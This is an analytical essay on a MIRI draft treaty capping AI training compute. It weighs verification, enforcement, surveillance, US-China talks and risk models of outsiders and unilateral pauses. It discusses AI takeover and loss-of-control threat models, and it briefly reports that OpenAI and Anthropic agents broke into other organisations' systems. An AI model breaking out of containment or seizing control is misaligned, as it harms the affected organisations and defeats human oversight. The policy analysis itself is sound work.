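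Secret work is harder to rule out for AI than for nuclear weapons. Better training methods can make the same chips more dangerous, in effect tripling their power each year, while uranium's power stays the same. A training run is also harder to detect than a nuclear test, which shakes the ground, because it gives off little besides heat. The IAEA monitors about 700 declared nuclear facilities, while Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 10,000 to 30,000 data centres large enough to hold 100 H100s. However, only some of those data centres contain AI chips, and the draft would move small clusters into fewer buildings.

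### The ozone precedent

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is a more encouraging precedent for dealing with non-signatories. It restricted chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, at first mainly the CFCs used in refrigerators and spray cans. Every member of the United Nations has joined it, while some have not joined the nuclear treaty.

The Montreal Protocol's trade rules helped discourage countries from staying out. Members had to stop buying CFCs from non-members, and later also had to stop selling CFCs to them and stop buying their refrigerators. Without these rules, a non-member could have taken over the exports of factories that closed in member countries, so staying out would have become more profitable with each new member.

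Suppose a country saves $50 million a year by staying out and earns $200 million a year from exporting refrigerators containing CFCs. If members make up a tenth of its market, staying out costs it $20 million in lost exports, so it has no reason to join. Once they make up more than a quarter, it loses more than it saves. Every country that joins after that adds to the pressure on the rest. Richer members also paid much of the cost for poorer ones, which had ten extra years to comply.

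The draft's chip rules could work similarly on states that want AI for ordinary purposes. The more chip makers and cloud companies the coalition included, the harder it would be to run a modern economy outside it. This pressure seems likely to bring in most countries, since most have no plan to build a superintelligence.

But the ozone trade rules worked because a CFC producer needs customers, and a state that built a superintelligence it could control might not need any. Being the only state to build one would also be worth more if everyone else stopped. The chip rules only make the reward for staying out harder to get, whereas the ozone rules removed it. Industry also had substitutes for CFCs, and CFC producers could sell some of them. A company that stops training frontier models can still sell existing models and narrow AI, but these don't do the same job as the model it didn't build.

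The protocol also shows how long cheating can last. Emissions of CFC-11, a banned chemical, rose after 2012. Scientists reported the rise in 2018 and traced much of it to eastern China in 2019, and emissions then fell. This counts as a success because the ozone layer could survive several years of illegal production. Six years would be more than enough time for a secret AI project, and air sampling could not detect one from far away.

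### War and false accusations

The most serious risk of enforcement is war. Under Article XII, members may not treat one another's Protective Actions as provocations, but a non-signatory hasn't agreed to that and would probably regard an airstrike as an act of war. The draft cites the right of self-defence in Article 51 of the UN Charter. Many governments would reject that argument because Article 51 refers to an armed attack, and a training run isn't one.

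Suppose that bombing a data centre in a nuclear-armed state had a 2% chance of starting a war that killed two billion people. The expected loss would be 40 million lives, the same as from a 0.5% chance of killing all eight billion people alive. Suppose also that the project had a 10% chance of killing everyone and that an attack was certain to stop it. The attack would then save lives on average if the evidence was more than 5% likely to be correct.

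That conclusion should make supporters of the cap uneasy. Few people would accept bombing another country on evidence that is 95% likely to be wrong, and a rival could use the same calculation to justify attacking first. Scher and colleagues treat military action as a last resort, and they want the rules to be explicit so that outsiders know what to avoid. Explicit rules might well prevent some wars, but they could also make each disputed satellite image a possible reason to start one.

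Innocent sites would often come under suspicion. If a test had a false alarm rate of 1%, checking 10,000 to 30,000 data centres would wrongly flag 100 to 300 of them. The draft allows only 20 challenge inspections a year in any one member's territory. Inspectors may also have to visit other heavy users of electricity, and Scher and colleagues suggest checking all aluminium smelters in case somebody has converted one into a data centre.

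A member under false suspicion could explain itself within days under Article XI. A non-signatory has no such procedure. It could invite inspectors in, but that may not satisfy accusers who have made up their minds. The United States invaded Iraq in 2003 over weapons of mass destruction that turned out not to exist, after UN inspectors had spent months searching for them. Scher and colleagues cite the American bombing of Iraq in 1998 as a precedent for Protective Actions, which could go wrong in the way the later invasion did.

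Whoever misused these powers might also escape punishment. The Council could find afterwards that an attack was unnecessary, but the United States or China could veto that finding if it was the attacker.

### Surveillance

Enforcement requires governments to watch people as well as chips. Under Article IX, American and Chinese officials could interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics, place auditors in some organisations, and track where people worked. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff. A wider programme could cover many more people, since tens of millions may have at least basic technical knowledge of AI.

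Scher and colleagues concede that officials could abuse these powers, but argue that continuing on the current course is worse for freedom. If a company built an obedient superintelligence, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology in history, with little to stop them from ruling permanently. A halt would give time to build institutions that could prevent this. They add that the United States already conducts extensive surveillance, inspects nuclear plants and restricts nuclear research. They also argue that narrow powers, transparency and control by several countries would limit abuse.

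A critic can reply that this compares surveillance that is certain with a dictatorship that may never happen. If superintelligence is decades away, or if nobody can control it, the danger of ten people ruling through it shrinks, but the monitoring still starts at once. The monitoring might also be hard to end. Officials who had tracked researchers for thirty years would have jobs and budgets to defend, and they could always point to some remaining risk.

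The critic can add that control by several countries is an odd safeguard when one of the two leading members is a one-party state. China would receive everything the technical body learned, including reports on researchers abroad. A researcher's home government may also supervise the interviews. Its presence could protect an American from improper questions, but a Chinese engineer who knew of a secret project would be unlikely to mention it in front of Chinese officials. The draft promises asylum to whistleblowers, but this helps only those who can leave the country.

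The objection gets stronger as training becomes cheaper. In the first year, inspectors would mostly deal with companies that own expensive equipment, and very few individuals have more than 16 H100s. The research rules are meant to keep it that way, so that nobody has to monitor home computers. Critics who accept chip inspections could still object to monitoring researchers, but they would need another way to stop the number of chips required for a dangerous system from falling.

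On balance, MIRI's answer works better for the chip rules than for the research rules. Inspecting a data centre doesn't intrude on anyone's private life, and governments already inspect factories and power stations. Tracking thousands of people because of what they know is much more intrusive, and the draft has fewer safeguards for them than for the companies' secrets.

### Talks and bills by December 2026

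The United States and China have begun to talk about AI, but the announcements contain no limit on training. Their teams discussed AI during trade consultations in September 2026, according to China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Later that month, Trump and Xi set up a regular dialogue, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes statements in which both governments promised another exchange in November and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

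Bessent told an audience in November that the work had begun. Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026) reported that he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. Sputnik is a Russian state outlet, but it quotes him directly. It is unclear from his remarks whether the promised November exchange had taken place.

On 19 November, Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in any military decision made with AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes the Chinese news agency's account, in which Xi spoke of ensuring that AI "remains under human control". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* pointed out that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Neither government has explained how anyone would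 check compliance.

Scher and colleagues sketch a path to their agreement that starts with a joint declaration by the two leaders, followed by secure channels between officials. The 2026 talks have produced something like an unwritten declaration and a promise of secure channels. Next, each country would tell the other where its data centres are and give notice of large training runs. They would negotiate a cap only after that.

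Neither the US nor the Chinese government seems close to accepting such a cap. According to Frudd's report, Trump said after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations", but he rejected any that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". A cap at 10^24 FLOP isn't moderate by that standard. Bessent also said that the United States must stay ahead.

Some members of Congress want much more. According to the Free Beacon, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would ban building more AI computing capacity in the United States, as well as related exports. The bill would keep new American hardware from outsiders, including allies. Unlike a training cap, it would presumably let companies keep training large models on chips they already had. In November, Representative Yassamin Ansari called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development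 with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and said this couldn't wait until 2027.

It will probably have to. Trump opposes what he calls "globalist regulation" of AI. Two narrower bills from Senator Mark Kelly, on human responsibility for military AI, had not passed by late November after five months. Bills that haven't passed when a new Congress meets in January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced.

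## Testing the claim that a cap hands leadership to rivals

When the heads of leading AI companies called for a slowdown in September 2026, President Trump answered that "the only one that is happy about it is China", according to NPR. The Free Beacon had objected in August that unilateral disarmament does not work. Both objections assume that whoever keeps training larger models will lead. Leading could mean having and controlling the best AI systems, which brings military and economic power, or it could mean being the first to build a system that nobody controls, in which case the leading country would be among the victims.

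### When the prize is a lottery ticket

*Why I Think Pause is Impossible*, a LessWrong post, uses game theory to argue that a pause would not hold. Rivals usually cooperate because they expect to keep dealing with each other. Suppose a state can gain 10 points by breaking an agreement, but retaliation costs it 2 points every year afterwards, and it values each year 10% less than the one before. The retaliation adds up to 18 points, so the state keeps its word. The post gives this as roughly the reason the Cold War didn't end in nuclear war.

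A race to superintelligence is different because it could end the game. If the winner became too powerful for anyone to punish, a state would weigh a gain of 10 points against no loss. The winner wouldn't need total control at first, only enough ability to improve faster than its rivals could follow.

This argument holds only if the winner can control what it built. A commenter on *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* pointed out that once alignment can fail, the prize is "a lottery rather than a clear reward". Suppose a leader values a lasting mutual halt at 1, sole control of a superintelligence at 3, and a takeover by the AI at 0. Even if breaking the halt guaranteed coming first, it would be worthwhile only if the chance of keeping control were more than one in three. If takeover could be sudden, a hurried project would have a poor chance of keeping control, because nobody could correct a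 mistake.

The same example shows why leaders might race anyway. If a leader is sure that a rival will otherwise build a superintelligence and rule with it, a mutual halt is no longer an option. If the leader values life under that rival at 0.1, racing is worthwhile with any chance of control above about 3%. The possibility of sudden takeover therefore gives rivals a strong reason to stop together but a much weaker one to stop alone. It also has no effect on a leader who doesn't believe in it.

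### Power short of superintelligence

Many useful and dangerous systems would be far too weak to take over the world, and a rival that had them would keep control of them. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, describes this possibility in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). Some people expect AI to be, for now, "only" as important as the industrial revolution. Buterin notes that AI of that importance would still change the world, as people outside Europe learned in the nineteenth century when their opponents had industry and they didn't. China, for example, had to give up Hong Kong in 1842 after a war in which Britain used steamships.

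Hacking is probably the best current example. Chinese hackers have used a program built on an open-weight model against Taiwanese government websites, according to the Free Beacon. The Free Beacon argues that no sane leader would give up advanced cybersecurity tools in the hope that somebody else would punish an attacker. A low cap wouldn't take away existing tools, but members would have to defend against an outsider's improving attacks with ageing models. They could exempt new models for cyber defence, though a model that finds weaknesses in software can usually also help exploit them.

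Other military losses would be smaller. Systems that steer drones or recognise targets are narrow AI, and most of them probably need far less computation than the cap allows.

The economic advantage would build up slowly. If an outsider's economy grew one percentage point a year faster because of better AI, after twenty years it would be 22% larger than otherwise. With five extra points a year, it would be about 2.7 times as large, and the outsider could spend some of the difference on weapons.

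How much this matters depends on who the outsider is. If the United States adopted a low cap alone, the outsider would be China, and Trump's remark would have some force. If both countries adopted it, the outsiders would be smaller powers. American companies would keep the strongest existing models, and the United States would keep most of the chips, so a joint cap would tend to preserve the American lead. China's government might well refuse to join for that reason, or demand something in return.

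Amodei, quoted by NPR, says that any agreement with China must have "ironclad verifiability" or be limited enough that cheating "would not be militarily existential". A cap at 10^24 FLOP lasting several decades could hardly meet the second condition. A party that cheated by training frontier models for ten years while everyone else kept to the cap might gain a decisive military advantage even without a superintelligence. MIRI's cap would therefore have to rely on inspection, while a pause of a few months might be safe with weaker checks.

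### When an outsider makes a cap worse than none

Even if nobody wins, an outsider could still cause a catastrophe that the cap was meant to prevent. Whether the cap then does more harm than good depends on four numbers:

- R is the risk of catastrophe without a cap.
- L is the risk if the cap holds and development resumes later.
- O is the risk if an outsider builds a superintelligence first.
- s is the chance that an outsider does so.

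With the cap, the total risk is

(1 − s) × L + s × O.

If O is greater than L, this exceeds R only when

s > (R − L) / (O − L).

This formula and the numbers below are illustrative and do not come from any of the works discussed here. With R = 30%, L = 10% and O = 50%, the cap raises the risk only if an outsider has more than a 50% chance of building a superintelligence first. The total risk is 18% at s = 20% and 38% at s = 70%, compared with 30% without a cap.

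If O is no higher than R, and L is lower than R, the cap cannot raise the risk. An outsider would then be no more dangerous than the companies that would otherwise have built the system, and it might not succeed in building one. People who think a cap backfires therefore have to believe that the outsider is more dangerous than today's race.

The next table keeps R at 30% and shows how high s must be before the cap makes things worse.

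| Risk if the cap holds (L) | O = 30% | O = 50% | O = 70% | O = 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Never | 50% | 33% | 25% |
| 20% | Never | 33% | 20% | 14% |
| 25% | Never | 20% | 11% | 8% |

The bottom row weakens the case for the cap, because it shows that even a fairly unlikely outsider can cancel the benefit if the delay produces little progress on safety. The value of keeping outsiders back therefore depends on how well members use the delay.

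The length of the cap matters too, because an outsider gets another chance every year. Suppose the risk starts at 30%, safety research lowers it by a tenth each year, and O stays at 50%. The cap then helps at first but becomes harmful if it lasts too long.

| Yearly chance that an outsider builds first | Best length of cap | Total risk at that length | Worse than no cap after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 18 years | 12% | 91 years |
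| 2% | 12 years | 17% | 45 years |
| 5% | 6 years | 25% | 15 years |

A halt lasting decades is therefore a good plan only if members can keep the yearly chance of an outsider building superintelligence very low. Since 1970, the chance of a new nuclear state emerging has averaged about 7% a year. At that rate, an outsider would have roughly an even chance of succeeding within ten years. In the example with R = 30%, L = 10% and O = 50%, a cap stops helping at almost exactly that point. But a superintelligence is probably much harder to build than a bomb, and an outsider would almost certainly not be able to build one in the first year.

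The formula leaves out war. If enforcing the cap added harm equal to two percentage points of catastrophe risk, the 50% threshold would fall to 45%. The formula also leaves out rule by a hostile state and the benefits people lose by waiting, and it treats s and O as independent, though they probably affect each other.

### How dangerous an outsider would be

There is no direct evidence about O, since nobody has built a superintelligence. In the discussion of the 2023 essay *AI pause will likely backfire*, one contributor argued that a halt by a single country or company gives an advantage to the least responsible developers. This is a plausible reason for O to be high, but it doesn't measure how much less careful the remaining developers would be.

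Enforcement could make them more dangerous. A project that expects sabotage or an airstrike has a reason to hide and hurry, and it can't easily ask outsiders to test its system. So the measures that lower s may raise O. Suppose they cut s from 60% to 30% but raise O from 50% to 70%. The total risk still falls, from 34% to 28%, but by much less than if O had stayed at 50%.

An outsider could also be safer than today's leaders. It would have fewer chips, which would give its researchers more time with each model, and it might have no close competitor to beat. If members published their safety research, an outsider that built a superintelligence in the tenth year of a cap could apply ten years of that work, provided it wanted to. In that case O would fall along with L, and a long cap would look better than in the last table.

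The incidents of 2026 are more relevant to R. OpenAI and Anthropic both had agents break into other organisations' systems, so being a leading American company doesn't guarantee control. Chinese companies haven't reported anything comparable, but they may have looked less hard or published less. It would help to run the same containment tests on agents from American and Chinese companies, and to see which companies stop work after a failure. Even then, care with today's models would be only weak evidence about a superintelligence.

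People who think alignment is extremely hard have the least reason to worry about who builds first. If R = 90%, L = 50% and O = 95%, the cap backfires only if s is above 89%. Zvi's *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused* (2026) gives several reasons the risk could be that high. The company might have to get the system's goals exactly right on the first try, it might know what to do but carry it out badly, or it might align the system and then use it in a way that still ends in disaster. Zvi respects these arguments but isn't fully convinced.

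Alexander is more hopeful. In exchanges that Zvi reproduces, he puts the overall chance of doom at 25%. His fallback plan is for careful companies to use their lead to work on safety, and he thinks a really good version of it has a 90% or greater chance of success. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, found it "extremely wild" to expect success with a lead of 6 to 12 months. Who leads matters a great deal to Alexander, who thinks a careful company with time to spare would be much safer than average, but it matters less to Habryka, who doesn't expect even the careful company to succeed.

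### The dispute about stopping alone

Much of the argument about leadership confuses stopping together with stopping alone. Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* makes fun of this in an invented dialogue. The supporter keeps proposing that America and China both slow down, and the opponent keeps replying that China will race ahead while America pauses. The supporter wants to discuss the better objections, that China might refuse or secretly cheat, but they never get to them.

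Some people do want companies or countries to stop alone, and Alexander opposes them. He calls their position SURA, for "Stop Unilaterally + Raise Awareness". Under SURA, as he defines it, careful companies must stop regardless of what their competitors do, and worried employees should quit. A country that takes the danger seriously should also ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects other countries to continue.

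His fallback plan works only if careful companies are ahead near the end, and a company that stops now loses that lead. If no global pause follows, companies that care less about safety will lead in the last few months.

Three days after Alexander's post, Irving replied that this was the weakest form of a unilateral pause. A company could announce that it had stopped its large training runs, or all research on new capabilities, and resume if nobody followed. It could define the pause by its existing teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors. Later it could adjust the rules to fit what others were willing to do.

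With the resume clause, a pause can reduce risk even if it is much less likely to persuade other countries to join. Suppose, using the same illustrative risks, that one country stops and has probability q of persuading the others. If they join, the risk is 10%. If they don't and the country stays stopped, an outsider builds first and the risk is 50%. The pause then lowers the risk below the 30% baseline only if q is above 50%. If the country instead resumes with a smaller lead when the others don't join, and the risk is then 32%, q only has to exceed about 9%.

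The probability q should count only agreements that would not have happened without the pause, and a sceptic may put q at 3% or less. But a conditional pause probably gives a rival more reason to join than an unconditional one. A rival that ignores an unconditional pause gets the lead without competition, whereas if it ignores a conditional pause, the side that paused resumes training.

A promise to resume also has to be believable, and so does a promise to stay stopped if others join. Managers would have to decide whether a competitor had slowed down or was just between training runs, and Irving worries about this kind of ambiguous evidence.

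Buterin objects to Alexander's fallback for another reason. He thinks it is much the same as openly nationalist calls to win the race, because in both cases people who consider themselves the good ones build dangerous AI before anyone worse can. He prefers rules that would still work well if everyone followed them, whereas if an American company and a Chinese company each decide they are the careful one, both will accelerate. In a reply quoted by Pace (2026) in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, Alexander repeated that he prefers a mutual pause and accepted that careful companies might fail to arrange one among themselves.

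Buterin is right that anyone can use this reasoning, but his point doesn't help a careful company decide what to do once the others have refused to stop. Irving's conditional pause is a better answer because it tests whether the others will refuse.

### From a company's pause to a national cap

Anthropic gave a small example of a company slowing down alone in late November 2026, when it postponed pre-training, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model until at least January, as Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. UA.News (2026) reported in *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* that dozens of engineers had already moved from improving the model's capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. Smaller research runs continued. Amodei said that no incident had caused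 the delay and that the company would extend it if safeguards weren't ready.

This differs from Irving's proposal because restarting depends on Anthropic's own safeguards, not on what competitors do. It also gives up little of the company's lead. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that such a delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks his model somewhat understates this. Because the pause gives up so little, even a tiny chance of persuading others to join would justify it, but it gains almost no time if they don't.

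UA.News reports that OpenAI's leaders responded within hours by proposing flexible limits on how far a superintelligence could exceed human intelligence, which is a policy proposal rather than a matching pause.

There is some evidence that companies copy each other's safety practices. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then nearly always take more interest in it. Zvi quotes this in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* and points out that, as Amodei admits, a company can influence the industry this way even if it loses the technical lead. This is less encouraging for a national cap, because the Chinese government doesn't compete with Washington for the same engineers.

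Several parts of Irving's plan would still work for a country. A government could pause large training runs, say publicly what would make it resume, and fund alignment research in the meantime. It could start with its own definition of a training run and adjust it during negotiations. Unlike a single company, it could also stop all domestic competitors at once by law. And it wouldn't run short of money for safety research because customers left, as a company that pauses alone may.

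Resuming training would be harder under a cap than after a company's own pause, because a company can restart a run within days but a legislature may need months to repeal a cap. The law should therefore set the conditions under which the cap ends. A government would have intelligence agencies to judge whether rivals had stopped, but some of those rivals could have secret military projects. If it misjudged them, the country could lose its military position, which is a greater loss than a company losing customers.

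The lead also limits how long the offer can stay open. If China is about seven months behind and the United States wants to keep two months of that lead, negotiators have five months. The talks that produced the first American-Soviet limits on nuclear missiles took two and a half years, from 1969 to 1972. CNA's *Why AI leaders are calling for a slowdown* (2026) cites an expert who thinks an AI slowdown could be harder to negotiate than the Cold War treaties. A conditional national pause would probably have to start with something simpler than MIRI's full agreement, such as a temporary halt at the largest data centres.

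Lifland proposes that the United States pause AI research and development as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, American companies would resume as slowly as they could without losing, while the government tried to slow China down. He thinks making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead, so international coordination is probably necessary.

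Amodei, whose essay Lifland was answering, still calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable". One of his reasons is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. Lifland's plan partly meets this concern because America would resume before it lost the race, but the government could resume too late or fail to notice a secret project.

### Agreeing first

Governments could avoid the timing problem by agreeing before anyone stops. In an interview at Davos in January 2026, which Shapira replays in *Special Report*, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said "I think so" when asked whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every other company and country would pause too. He added that the coordination would be hard. A pledge like this requires nothing of the person making it until everyone else has agreed, so it is weaker evidence of commitment than a conditional pause.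 But if enough leaders made it, they would at least know that nobody wanted to race for its own sake.

Susan Rice, President Obama's former national security adviser, wants America and China to negotiate a freeze. According to NPR, neither country would train or release new models until both could ensure that leading AI systems can't escape human control. Rice still wants America to win the race if it can do so safely, but she thinks Americans have more in common with people in China than with AI agents that might control both.

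Rice's proposal suits the risk of a sudden takeover well, because it treats the AI as the main opponent and doesn't require either country to stop first. It is less suited to risks short of takeover, because the two governments would still be military rivals during the freeze, and each would want proof that the other wasn't secretly training better hacking models. Her condition for ending the freeze could also be hard to meet, as could MIRI's requirement of a scientific consensus.

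The MIRI draft is closer to Rice's freeze than to SURA, since it can't work unless both the United States and China join. The fair objection to it is that China may refuse to join, or may join and cheat, and enforcement would have to prevent the cheating. The possibility that a lone American pause would help China is not enough reason to reject the draft.

### If a hostile state is the bigger danger

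Some people think an AI takeover is unlikely and worry more about living under a hostile government that has the best AI. The calculation so far leaves out this concern, because it counts an outsider's success as harmless if the AI obeys the outsider.

Suppose rule by a hostile state is half as bad as catastrophe, and an outsider who built a controllable superintelligence first would have a 40% chance of imposing it. Without a cap, the chance of hostile rule is 4%, because the members would probably stay ahead. Suppose also that someone puts the risk of takeover at only 2% without a cap, 1% if the cap holds and 3% if an outsider builds first. That person should oppose the cap if s is above about 14%. Leaving out the risk of hostile rule would raise their threshold to 50%.

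For someone who starts from 30%, 10% and 50%, the same assumptions lower the threshold only from 50% to 43%. Hostile rule matters less to them because they think an outsider who builds a superintelligence has an even chance of losing control of it. People who agree completely about China can therefore still disagree about a cap, because they differ on how likely takeover is.

Those who fear hostile rule also have to count the danger of tyranny at home, which Scher and colleagues give as a reason for a halt. Suppose the chance of any kind of tyranny without a cap is 20% instead of 4%. Suppose also, optimistically, that the members' institutions could prevent it by the time development resumed. The threshold for the person who thinks takeover unlikely then rises from 14% back to about 50%.

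Carlsmith wants societies to be able to restrain AI development, but he asks supporters to admit that new evidence could outweigh the case for particular ways of doing it. For example, evidence that an outsider was close to building a controllable superintelligence would give members a reason to resume training, unless they could still stop the outsider or persuade it to join.
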